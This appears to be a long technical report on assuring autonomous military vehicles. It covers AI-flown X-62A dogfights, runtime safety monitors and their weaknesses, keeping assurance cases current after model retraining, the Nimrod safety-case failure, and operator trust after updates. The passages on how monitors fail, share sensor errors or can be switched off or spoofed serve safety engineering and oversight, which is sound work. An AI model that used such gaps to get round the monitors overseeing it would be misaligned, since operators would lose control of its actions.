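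In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in just over a second.

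Defense One (2024) reports that two human pilots were aboard the X-62A for safety and that they never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. That record does not include automatic trips. Gray, who served as a safety pilot, had evidently experienced some, since he said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". The official accounts do not give the number of automatic trips.

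Twenty-one flights without an accident would be weak evidence that the agents alone are safe, because the formula for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper limit of about 13% on the chance of an accident per flight. The much longer record of the safety trips and a pilot's ability to take over are better reasons for confidence. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the work had moved ahead of formal verification methods for AI. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said in April 2024 that there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

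An uncrewed jet such as the YFQ-42A cannot fully adopt the X-62A's method because it has no safety pilot to take control. Its backup has to fly the aircraft home and land it, or end the flight where a crash would harm nobody. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, but a remote operator needs a working radio link and takes time to react. In the altitude example, the aircraft would lose another 100 metres during one extra second of delay.

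### Later flights

ACE flights continued in 2024. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat that May. The aircraft has since been used for work beyond dogfighting. In the Have Remy project, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, AI agents practised evading missiles in more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that engineers could test an update in hours and load it onto the aircraft in the field. The project also tried software that monitors whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. Such a monitor could warn of trouble before the aircraft nears any physical limit.

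*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised X-62A testing for leaving out real sensors, uncooperative opponents and contested environments. In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a real T-38 trainer. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The flights addressed the lack of real sensors, although the announcement describes no enemy interference with the sensor.

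A parallel project that month installed another supplier's agent and tested enhanced safety rules, which keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers finished the ground tests for both projects within three months. The next upgrade will add a radar.

### Where runtime monitors fall short

Many safety boundaries are harder to specify than an altitude limit. A supply vehicle's monitor, for example, would have to determine how deep a puddle is or whether a bank will collapse under the wheels. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Limits can also conflict, as when pulling up to avoid the ground would take an aircraft into another one overhead. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised designers with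 several recovery functions to prioritize them, which requires someone to decide in advance which accident would be worse.

A command can also be physically safe but cause the mission to fail. For example, a supply vehicle may avoid every obstacle on a long detour but run out of fuel before it reaches the soldiers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly concerned dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

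Monitors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the supply vehicle's monitor makes 10 checks a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million. A fleet of 60 vehicles, each driving six hours a day, would still make about 13 needless stops a day. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these stops but make late interventions more likely. The 2017 edition of F3269 warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence, and soldiers who lose patience may find a way to turn the monitor off. The same edition also treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex software was at fault. A team can therefore compare how often the monitor intervenes under each release, which may reveal a worse planner before anyone is hurt.

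A monitor cannot correct a sensor error that it shares with the main controller. If both use an altimeter that reads 100 metres too high, both will treat a dangerous altitude as safe. An input manager can catch this by comparing the altimeter with a second, independent instrument. Checking whether a person is on the track is harder. A monitor that uses the planner's camera model will miss the same people the planner does. A simple laser rangefinder would detect that something was there, but it would also make the vehicle brake for tall grass, which soldiers had complained about. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report its uncertainty and return "unknown" when it cannot tell. The monitor could then slow the vehicle when uncertainty is high, but this would not help when the software is wrong but reports low uncertainty.

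The Department of Defense lists runtime assurance as a defence against corrupted code, because the monitor can overrule the code's commands. That protection is weak if the same malware can also reach the monitor, so the monitor needs its own protected computer or memory. Enemies can exploit even a monitor that works perfectly. A few cardboard boxes on the track could stop a convoy where it is easy to attack, and false navigation signals could make an aircraft turn back from a boundary it has not reached. A fixed altitude floor that protects an aircraft in training might also stop it from diving to escape a missile.

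For some goals, no simple check or safe fallback may exist. A monitor can confirm that a target is inside the permitted area and that an operator approved the attack. But to confirm that the target is an enemy truck and not an ambulance, it would have to solve the same recognition problem as the learned model it supervises. A second learned model could check the first, but it would be just as hard to verify and might make the same mistake. Holding fire prevents an attack on the wrong target but may leave friendly troops undefended. Once a missile is launched, the aircraft's own fallback cannot recall it.

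## Keeping the assurance case current

A software update can make test results, security scans and hazard analyses out of date, just as it can break a runtime monitor's assumptions. The assurance case is a good place to track this evidence because it records what each piece is for. But a case that takes months to write is of little use to a team that ships every two weeks, unless the team can update the case almost as fast as the software.

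An invented example is an unarmed surveillance drone that patrols roads in daylight. A learned model, the vehicle detector, examines its camera images. Whenever the detector reports a vehicle, the mission software makes the drone circle the vehicle for three minutes and sends pictures to an operator. The team has retrained the detector to recognise vehicles in snow, and release 2.4 will include the retrained version.

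### One argument for every kind of evidence

The evidence about such a drone is usually spread across several offices that use different words for risk. Kapusta and colleagues point out that security specialists talk about threats and exploits, safety engineers about hazards and mishaps, and lawyers about compliance. Separate reviews also make developers rerun tests and write slightly different reports for each office.

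An assurance case puts all this evidence under one top-level claim, such as "release 2.4 finds and reports vehicles on the patrolled roads without unacceptable risk". Security evidence supports the claims about tampering, safety analysis supports the claims about crashes, and tests of the model support the claims about finding vehicles. Proofs about the runtime monitor, along with its logs, support the claim that the drone stays inside its permitted area. These claims depend on each other. For example, the proof for the monitor assumes a maximum delay, which only tests on the drone's own computer can confirm.

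Engineers commonly draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each element its own shape. The example below covers one small part of the drone's case, the claim that it will not run out of power:

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The drone lands with at least 10 minutes of power left |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how the evidence or smaller goals support a goal | Add the time spent patrolling to the time spent circling |
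| Solution | Circle | Points to the evidence | Power measurements from 40 flights |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Sets the conditions | A 66-minute patrol on a 90-minute battery |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | States what the argument takes as true | The drone circles at most four vehicles per flight |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Explains why the strategy is reasonable | Nothing else in a flight takes much time |

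Four circles take 12 minutes, so the flight lasts 78 minutes and leaves 12 minutes in reserve. Arrows connect each goal to its support, and reviewers can follow them from the top-level claim down to the measurements. The notation makes an argument easier to inspect, but using it correctly doesn't make the argument sound.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the case. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook advises teams to document defeaters and answer them with counterarguments or safeguards. Three different doubts could apply to the drone's power reserve:

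- The claim may be false. On one flight, the drone landed with only six minutes left.
- The evidence may be wrong. The battery gauge read too high during the 40 flights.
- The evidence may be right but fail to support the claim. All 40 flights took place in summer, and batteries hold less charge in the cold.

The last of these matters for release 2.4, because the team retrained the detector for snow. Engineers could either answer the doubt by flying in winter or limit the claim to temperatures above 5 °C. If they can do neither before the release, the defeater should stay in the case, marked open, so that whoever accepts the risk can see it.

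### The Pentagon's three phases

In 2025, Kapusta and colleagues proposed a process with three phases: prepare, establish and maintain. To prepare, the team describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, then divides the top-level claim into smaller ones. It also decides what types of evidence each claim will need and how reviewers will accept the case. Making these decisions before testing is useful because a team that already has its results may be tempted to choose a standard that those results meet.

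The team then establishes assurance by repeatedly planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results and fixing the problems. Each cycle adds evidence until the designated reviewers accept the case.

Once the system is in use, the team maintains assurance by monitoring performance, data drift and incidents, collecting operators' feedback and controlling which version runs where. The plan must specify what a modification request has to contain, who reviews it and what triggers a reassessment. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common modification. They also make assurance conditional on the system staying within its scope, so the drone's assurance case would lapse if a commander sent the drone out at night, even if the software had not changed.

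Programs can reuse documents they already produce for safety and security reviews. However, the proposal does not assign roles or prescribe methods for assessing risk, and by its own account, programs would need more detail to apply it. For example, it calls for a protocol for retrained models but does not specify which flights the drone team should repeat.

### Evidence at every control gate

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, designed a way to build the assurance case inside the pipeline, described in *DevSecOps System Assurance* (Sanders, Ellison and Woody, 2021). In the planning phase, the development team sets out its claims, the evidence it needs and its measures. Developers then write the unit tests and add the code that will record the measurements. The build supplies scan results, and the test phase supplies results from regression and penetration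 tests. Release and deployment supply signatures and audits, and operations supply incident data and alerts.

A change passes each gate only if the measured risk is acceptable. The pipeline must be able to store assurance cases, support independent audits and trace each part of the implementation to the claims that rely on it. Sanders and colleagues expect people to run many gates at first, and teams to automate the repeatable steps as they mature. They also warn that manual tests often produce reports in formats that automated tools cannot read.

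For an autonomous system, this design is incomplete because it leaves safety and reliability for later work. A drone with no known security flaws could pass every gate and still run out of power. The design's two main measures are the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of security flaws, and a "confidence level" for the assurance case. Sanders and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the confidence level, and the Department of Defense's guidebook describes calculating overall confidence as difficult, especially when it depends on subjective judgements.

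*CERT GBSD Projects* (Woody, 2021) lists applying assurance cases among the institute's focus areas for the Air Force's new nuclear-armed intercontinental missile.

### Tracing a change to its evidence

To keep a case current without rebuilding it, a pipeline can follow five steps:

1. For each piece of evidence, the team records everything the result depends on, such as code, model weights, settings and test equipment. A tool stores a fingerprint of each file.
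2. When a change arrives, the tool compares the new fingerprints with the old ones.
3. It marks as stale any evidence that depends on something that changed, and follows the arrows upward to find the affected claims.
4. It reruns the checks that need no human. If a new result matches the old one, the claims above it can stand.
5. It sends everything else to a reviewer, including flight tests, hazard analyses and open defeaters.

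The hardest part is deciding when an old result may stand in for a new one. Two independent researchers, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, propose six conditions:

- An authorised person or tool signed the result.
- The check followed the rules currently in force for it.
- The result concerns the same intended use and setting.
- Every declared input has the same fingerprint in the new release.
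- The result has not passed its maximum age.
- The result was a pass.

In one design, a release gate decides whether a release can proceed and does not rely on the planning tool's choice of which checks to rerun. A mistake by the planner can waste time or hold up a release, but it cannot let through a release with a missing result. In tests, this gate stopped eight of nine faults and manipulations, including edited results and evidence from another deployment. A gate that checked only for signed, passing results under the current policy stopped three, and a gate that required only that all scheduled checks had passed stopped one.

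None of the gates caught changes that affected an undeclared dependency, which is something a result depends on but nobody has listed. If the drone team listed the flight code, battery and route as inputs to the power claim but forgot the detector, the gate would accept the 40 old flights as valid for release 2.4.

Reusing evidence also assumes that a check gives the same result for the same inputs, or that the team applies the same statistical rule to old and new results. A code scan usually meets the first condition, but a flight test may not because the wind and light change.

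*Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) examines a related problem that missing records can cause. Suppose a rule requires new simulations whenever the change log has an entry for the detector. If that entry is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the evidence looks complete without the simulations. The team can avoid this by keeping the list of required evidence separate from the pipeline's own reports.

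### How often traces are incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured undeclared dependencies in 714 public machine-learning pipelines. All of the pipelines used Data Version Control, which reruns a step only when a declared input changes. When they replayed 38,083 changes, the tool avoided 83% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, it reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind that result had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

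They inspected 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a real undeclared dependency in 36. In 14, the change could plausibly have altered the result. Steps that evaluate a model had the highest share of out-of-date reused results, at 4.9%. This is worrying because release decisions depend on the results of those steps.

In one case, the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected a line in its evaluation script, which affected statistics that measure how fair the valuations are. But the office had not declared the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old statistics. The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 changes before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

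Automatically declaring every code file that a step imports fixed most of the problem. It reduced the share of affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run again rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. The researchers also tried repeating a random 10% of the reused steps and declaring each dependency this exposed, but that removed at most 22% of the affected changes.

These were public software projects, and most were probably run less carefully than a weapons program, but they also had an easier task. A tool can find an imported file by reading the code, but it cannot discover that a battery claim depends on how many vehicles a camera model reports. An engineer has to know that or learn it from a simulation or a flight.

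### Three research systems

DARPA's ARCOS program aims to automate the evaluation of evidence about software so that certifiers can decide quickly whether a system's risk is acceptable. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes one ARCOS project, which generated evidence for a small drone on a surveillance mission. The researchers, from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, worked on a fail-safe program that checks for low battery, lost satellite navigation, lost communications and boundary violations. The program can send the drone home, make it hover or land it.

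Writing the requirements in a precise language revealed problems in the original description before any code was tested. The description did not specify what the drone should do if several failures happened together. It required the drone to fly home when the battery was low, which the drone could not do without satellite navigation. It also gave three boundary violations equal priority, so the response to two at once could have been unpredictable.

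The system for updating evidence continuously was less advanced. By March 2022, only two analysis tools worked with it, and the team demonstrated it on a basic Java project. One of the tools, Randoop, writes tests automatically. In a published sample, the settings stopped Randoop from outputting tests that reveal errors, and the evidence file recorded zero such tests. The sample is only an illustration of the file format, but it shows why a reviewer needs to see the settings behind a count like this. The drone existed only in simulation, and only one tool in the wider project had passed formal qualification.

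In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied an existing framework, the Evidential Tool Bus, to a self-parking car that uses a learned object detector to decide when to brake for pedestrians. The researchers, from the German institute fortiss and the car-parts company Denso, wrote the assurance argument as logical rules. Under one rule, the car counts as safe if its requirements are valid, its components are safe and the whole system has gone through certain checks. The Evidential Tool Bus works through the rules, calls the tool for each step, stores fingerprints of the resulting files and reports any step that fails.

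After a change, the framework separates goals that it must re-establish from those that may be unaffected. In the published example, a change to the requirements directly affected four goals. Another five needed new work only if the results for the first four changed. Avoiding unnecessary work on those five could save a lot of time if one of them requires days of simulation.

However, the researchers wrote the rules by hand and demonstrated integration with only one testing tool. That tool searches for scenarios in which the car fails, and its output counted as evidence for the testing goal. Completing the goal therefore meant only that the car had been tested, not that it had passed. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims were valid, and suggest adding confidence scores.

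The newest of the three systems, a continuous-assurance framework led by the University of Manchester, covers design, operation and later changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. One mathematical tool checks the logic of the robot's controls, and another, PRISM, calculates probabilities such as the chance of entering a forbidden area. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties PRISM checks, a plug-in reruns the analysis and redraws that part of the assurance case in GSN.

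After a software update, the full framework would classify goals as valid, invalid or uncertain. It would then prioritize evidence for renewal using estimates of cost and importance. So far, the researchers have built only the design phase. They link results from the logic checker by hand, and the robot has no learned components. PRISM's probabilities also come from a model, so they are only as good as its assumed error rates.

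One property in the example shows a limit of automatic updating. According to its description, a warning level of radiation always triggers the robot's cautious mode. The formula requires only that, at some point, the radiation is at the warning level while the robot is in that mode. A robot that failed to enter cautious mode after an earlier warning could still satisfy the formula. A tool can recalculate this result after every change, but a person has to notice that the formula and the description differ.

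None of these demonstrations updated the case for a military system in service. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) schedule European demonstrations of incremental certification for 2027–2029 and trials of the whole cycle under realistic conditions for 2029–2030. They work at fortiss, which offers to build such demonstrators, so they have a reason to promote the technology. This makes their judgement that it is not yet ready for defence fairly credible.

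### What a retrained detector changes

Neither the Pentagon's process nor the Software Engineering Institute's design lists all the evidence that an autonomous system needs. The table below lists it for the surveillance drone. Every item should also have a maximum age, even if nothing else makes it expire.

| Claim | Evidence | Producer | What makes it expire | After the detector update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
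| The release contains only approved, untampered parts | Component list, scans, signed build record | Pipeline | A new build or a newly published flaw | Expired |
| The team has dealt with likely attacks | Threat model, attack tests | Security engineers, independent testers | A new connection, component, data source or type of attack | Needs review, because new training images could be poisoned |
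| Known hazards have adequate safeguards | Hazard analysis | Safety engineers | A new function or use, an accident or a near miss | Needs review, because the detector affects the flight path |
| The flight controls keep the drone stable | Code analysis, bench tests, flight tests | Flight-control team | A change to the flight code, airframe, payload or timing | Survives if timing is within limits |
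| The training data represents the defined scope | Data log, checks of coverage and labels | Data team | New images, labels or scope | Expired |
| The detector finds enough vehicles in each condition | Scores on hidden images | Independent testers | New weights or camera, drift, or overused test images | Expired |
| The software meets its deadlines | Longest response times on the drone's computer | Pipeline and test bench | New software, weights or computer | Expired |
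| The mission software responds safely to detections | Interface specification, closed-loop simulation | Mission-software team | New mission software, or detections with a different meaning or error pattern | Expired |
| The simulator is realistic enough | Comparison with live flights | Simulation team, accrediting official | A new airframe, sensor or purpose | Flight model survives; camera images need a new comparison |
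| The monitor keeps the drone within its limits | Proof, timing tests, flights that trigger the monitor | Monitor team | A change to the monitor, sensors, delays or permitted manoeuvres | Proof and flights survive if timing is within limits; timing tests expired |
| The whole drone completes its missions safely | Flight trials, field record | Government testers, operating unit | Any change that can alter its behaviour in flight | Survives in part, if a statistical argument supports reuse |
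| Operators understand its reports and mistakes | Trials with operators | Human-factors testers | A new display or a different pattern of errors | Needs review |
| The unit can notice problems and undo an update | Monitoring plan, labelled field images, rollback test | Operating unit, developers | An incident, a drift alarm, a new region or a new file format | Plan survives; field error rates and rollback test expired |
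| An official has accepted the remaining risk | Signed acceptance | Responsible official | A change beyond what the official accepted | Needs review |

The update leaves the flight code, the mission software and the monitor unchanged, but every row still needs at least one check to remain valid. Doing smaller checks saves time. A timing test on the bench might take an hour, while repeating all the flights behind the flight-control and monitor claims could take weeks.

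Suppose the pipeline now works through the table. The scans find nothing new. The longest time to process an image rises from 60 to 70 milliseconds, still below the limit of 100, so the evidence about the flight controls and the monitor remains valid. The independent testers report that the new detector finds 94% of vehicles, up from 91%, and meets the requirement in every condition. A security engineer confirms that the snow images came from the unit's own flights and looks for signs that anyone staged scenes for the cameras.

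Then the closed-loop simulation reveals a problem. The new detector reports more vehicles, some of them real and some of them snowdrifts, and on the busiest simulated patrol the drone circles seven. The argument about power assumed no more than four. Seven circles take 21 minutes, which leaves

90 − 66 − 21 = 3 minutes

in reserve instead of 10. No single office would necessarily have found this. The security team saw no new flaw, the model's testers saw an improvement, and the flight-control team saw no change at all. The assurance case connects the detector to the battery, but only because somebody wrote down the assumption about circling and listed the detector as something it depends on.

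The team could limit the drone to four circles per flight, but that would change the mission software, cause more evidence to expire and leave some vehicles without a closer look. Shortening the patrol by seven minutes would restore the 10-minute reserve without changing any code. The claim in the case would then be narrower, and a reviewer would have to agree that the shorter patrol is still useful. The reviewer should also ask whether real roads carry more traffic than the simulated ones, and whether the battery lasts as long in the cold. If nobody can answer these questions yet, they stay in the case as open defeaters, and the unit could start with a few drones close to base.

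Zheng and colleagues recommend specifying explicitly what a learned component's output means and the conditions in which it should be reliable. These specifications would change with the model and its data. For the drone, the specification could include the expected number of false alarms per flight. The pipeline could then flag the new detector before running any simulation.

### The Nimrod safety case

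The best-known warning about assurance cases comes from Britain. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government, explains that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the safety case. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

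The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that the work became a paperwork exercise and lost the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

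The same thing could happen to an uncrewed vehicle. After 20 successful releases, a team may assume that the next one is safe and collect evidence just to complete the form. Automation could make this worse, because a tool can mark every item as passed each fortnight without anyone reading the argument.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, or looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that the drone will not run out of power will probably look for successful flights, while one who has to make it run out will look for busy roads and cold mornings. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists her objection among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments, dependence on the regulator's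 culture, and difficulty expressing uncertainty. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the Nimrod in describing a "Paperwork Culture", where employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

### Independent challenge and its limits

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who support safety cases, find the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject the criticism's premise that teams write safety cases only at the end of development. Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS, the method for building assurance arguments about learned components, so he has a stake in defending safety cases. The paper's point about timing is sound for DevSecOps, since both the Pentagon's process and the Software Engineering Institute's design begin the case during planning. Starting early lets a critic influence the design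 while it is still easy to change, though it does not remove the bias.

Others doubt that safety cases are especially prone to the problem. Leveson claimed that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. When safety engineers debated this claim, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment do not do the same. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic bias among capable assessors, who seem to work much the same way with or without safety cases. These are the impressions of experienced people, but assessors who share a bias may be unable to see it in each other.

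An independent challenger is the most direct remedy. The Nimrod's safety case failed despite having an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The challenger needs the time and expertise to look for failures, access to the raw results and the power to hold a release. For the drone, this could be an engineer from another program whose job is to find a patrol that drains the battery.

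Explicit defeaters help because they keep doubts on permanent record in the case. If a pilot reports a low battery warning, someone has to answer the report or leave it open where the approving official can see it. But authors may record only the doubts they can easily answer, so people outside the team should be able to add defeaters, and authors should not be able to close them on their own. Field incidents should also trigger new defeaters automatically.

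Very little evidence shows how well these remedies work. Habli and colleagues wrote that for most safety activities nobody had established whether they are effective or, if so, worth the cost. The published demonstrations of DesCert, the Evidential Tool Bus and the Manchester framework do not compare how many flaws reviewers find with and without them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla come closest to an empirical test, but they measured whether evidence was out of date, not whether people argued well from it. A program could run its own trial by planting flaws in copies of an assurance case, such as an expired flight test or a false assumption about traffic. The people who wrote the case and an independent challenger could then each look for the flaws, with and without a list of defeaters, and the program could compare how many they find.

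## Operator trust and approval task by task

An assurance case can give good reasons to rely on a release, but the soldiers who supervise the vehicle still decide when to take over. On a single drive, the same operator can trust the vehicle too much in situations it handles badly and too little in situations it handles well, taking over needlessly.

An update can cause both errors at once. Suppose a remote operator supervises the uncrewed supply vehicle in a daytime convoy. The route has 100 difficult places, 20 of them water crossings. Without the operator's help, release 4.7 would mishandle 10 of the crossings and none of the other places. The operator has learned this and takes over at every crossing, which prevents all 10 mistakes.

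For release 4.8, the team retrained the obstacle detector for night driving. Without intervention, the vehicle would now mishandle five places, half as many as before: one crossing, and four stretches where it misclassifies dust from the truck ahead as an obstacle and brakes hard. An operator with the old habits still takes over at every crossing, needlessly at 19 of them, and relies on the vehicle in the dust. As a result, four mistakes go uncorrected, compared with none before.

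### Experiments with updated software

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in an online game. Workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI system. They earned 4 cents for accepting the advice when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also get the right answer themselves for no reward. The system was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Workers could profit only by learning which kinds of object it got wrong.

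After 75 objects, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update added no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than teams that had received no update, because the workers had to relearn where the system failed. These workers saw the result of every decision, whereas an operator who takes over at a water crossing never finds out that the vehicle would have crossed safely, so old habits could last much longer in the field.

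Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on 5,000 examples were better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. A mature vehicle detector should lose fewer cases when it is retrained, because a model trained on 200 examples is crude. Release 4.8 would score 86 out of 90, or 96%, but its four new errors would still matter because they occur where the operator relies on the vehicle. A pipeline should therefore list the new errors as well as calculate the score.

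Developers can also penalise new errors during training. In the same research, this often made an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy more.

Users may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked people to match historical photographs using one of two face-recognition models, and switched between the models without telling them. They also ran a two-week diary study with 10 regular users of a photo-identification website. People struggled to notice the changes and developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Silent updates can also endanger drivers. Mohanty and colleagues cite a Tesla driver whose car swerved towards a median at high speed after an update in September 2023. Other drivers reported similar problems and were confused about what had changed.

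Telling people about an update doesn't necessarily help them judge it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) with 280 people recruited online. Participants corrected a simple simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava, then decided over five rounds whether to accept each updated version. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse. One group watched the old and new versions on the board where they had given their corrections, and another watched them on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

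When an update was harmful overall, the first group made the correct decision 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and the first group was more likely to say it could see the effect of its corrections. A release note that crews like may therefore do little to help them spot a worse release. The participants were not experts and the task was much simpler than driving, so the size of the effect may not carry over to soldiers.

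These results suggest that the release note for 4.8 should begin by telling operators that the vehicle now brakes hard in dust and that they should be ready to take over there. "Improved obstacle detection" would be true but would encourage the wrong reaction. A short video could show the two releases side by side on a dusty road.

An update notice can also restore unwarranted trust in the software. Solomon and colleagues cite research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which a brief notice of an update helped repair trust after failures. That repair is useful if the update fixed the fault, but the notice might restore trust just as well if the fault remains.

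### How to tell whether trust is calibrated

Testers can ask operators how much they trust the vehicle, count how often they take over, or compare their decisions with what the vehicle would have done. The table applies all of these to the convoy example, with invented questionnaire scores:

| Measure | Release 4.7 | Release 4.8, with old habits |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | 6 out of 7 | 6 out of 7 |
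| Takeovers at 100 difficult places | 20 | 20 |
| Relied on the vehicle when it was right | 80 of 90 (89%) | 76 of 95 (80%) |
| Took over when it would have been wrong | 10 of 10 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Only the last two rows, taken together, measure calibration, because they compare the operator's choices with the vehicle's ability. The questionnaire and the number of takeovers don't make that comparison, so they miss the problem completely. Testers need both rows, since an operator who always takes over would score 100% on the last row and zero on the one above. They also have to weigh the two scores by the consequences of each error, because a missed takeover might kill someone, while a needless one wastes a little time.

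Questionnaires can also fail to predict what operators do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Their answers to questionnaires before and after the trials did not predict how much they used the automation.

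The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This suggests poor calibration, although five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, and a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest effect. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high. Crews should therefore practise with a new release under realistic pressure, when they may be least likely to question it.

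Comparing an operator's decisions with the vehicle's ability is difficult because a takeover prevents testers from seeing what the vehicle would have done. Testers can record the route the vehicle was planning and simulate the rest of the drive, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) explains a similar problem with AI advice. When a person and an AI system reach the same answer, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the advice or would have chosen that answer anyway.

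A reliable vehicle also gives testers few chances to see an operator take over correctly. If it makes one serious mistake every 100 hours, testers need about 2,000 hours to see 20. They can instead plant faults in a simulator. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which pilots monitored four simulated drones for errors and chose one for a strike. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone, so the researchers could compare how pilots reacted to reliable and unreliable drones. Frequent faults may make people more alert than they would be after months of uneventful driving, so a good simulator result probably overstates how well they would perform in the field.

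### Trust measurements in air combat

DARPA's ACE program, whose AI agents flew the X-62A, also tried to measure pilots' trust during flight. The program aimed to have pilots leave a dogfight to an agent while they managed the wider battle. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, a team led by the company SoarTech first modelled trust from pilots' physiological data and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the agents' abilities.

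At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses. The Air Force Test Pilot School then hosted simulator trials in January 2023, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

In a closely related experiment, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers measured how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it and their mental workload. They validated these measures against questionnaires, which is weak support given what Ranes and colleagues found. They left the question of whether each pilot's trust was appropriate,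 too high or too low to future work.

Ranes and colleagues argue that the physiological measures they reviewed reflect stress more than trust, and left such data out of their analysis. A pilot's heart may race because the agent is flying badly, or because the aircraft is turning hard in a dogfight the agent is winning. Eye movements are more informative about attention, but a pilot who rarely checks the agent could be trusting it too much or correctly relying on a good agent.

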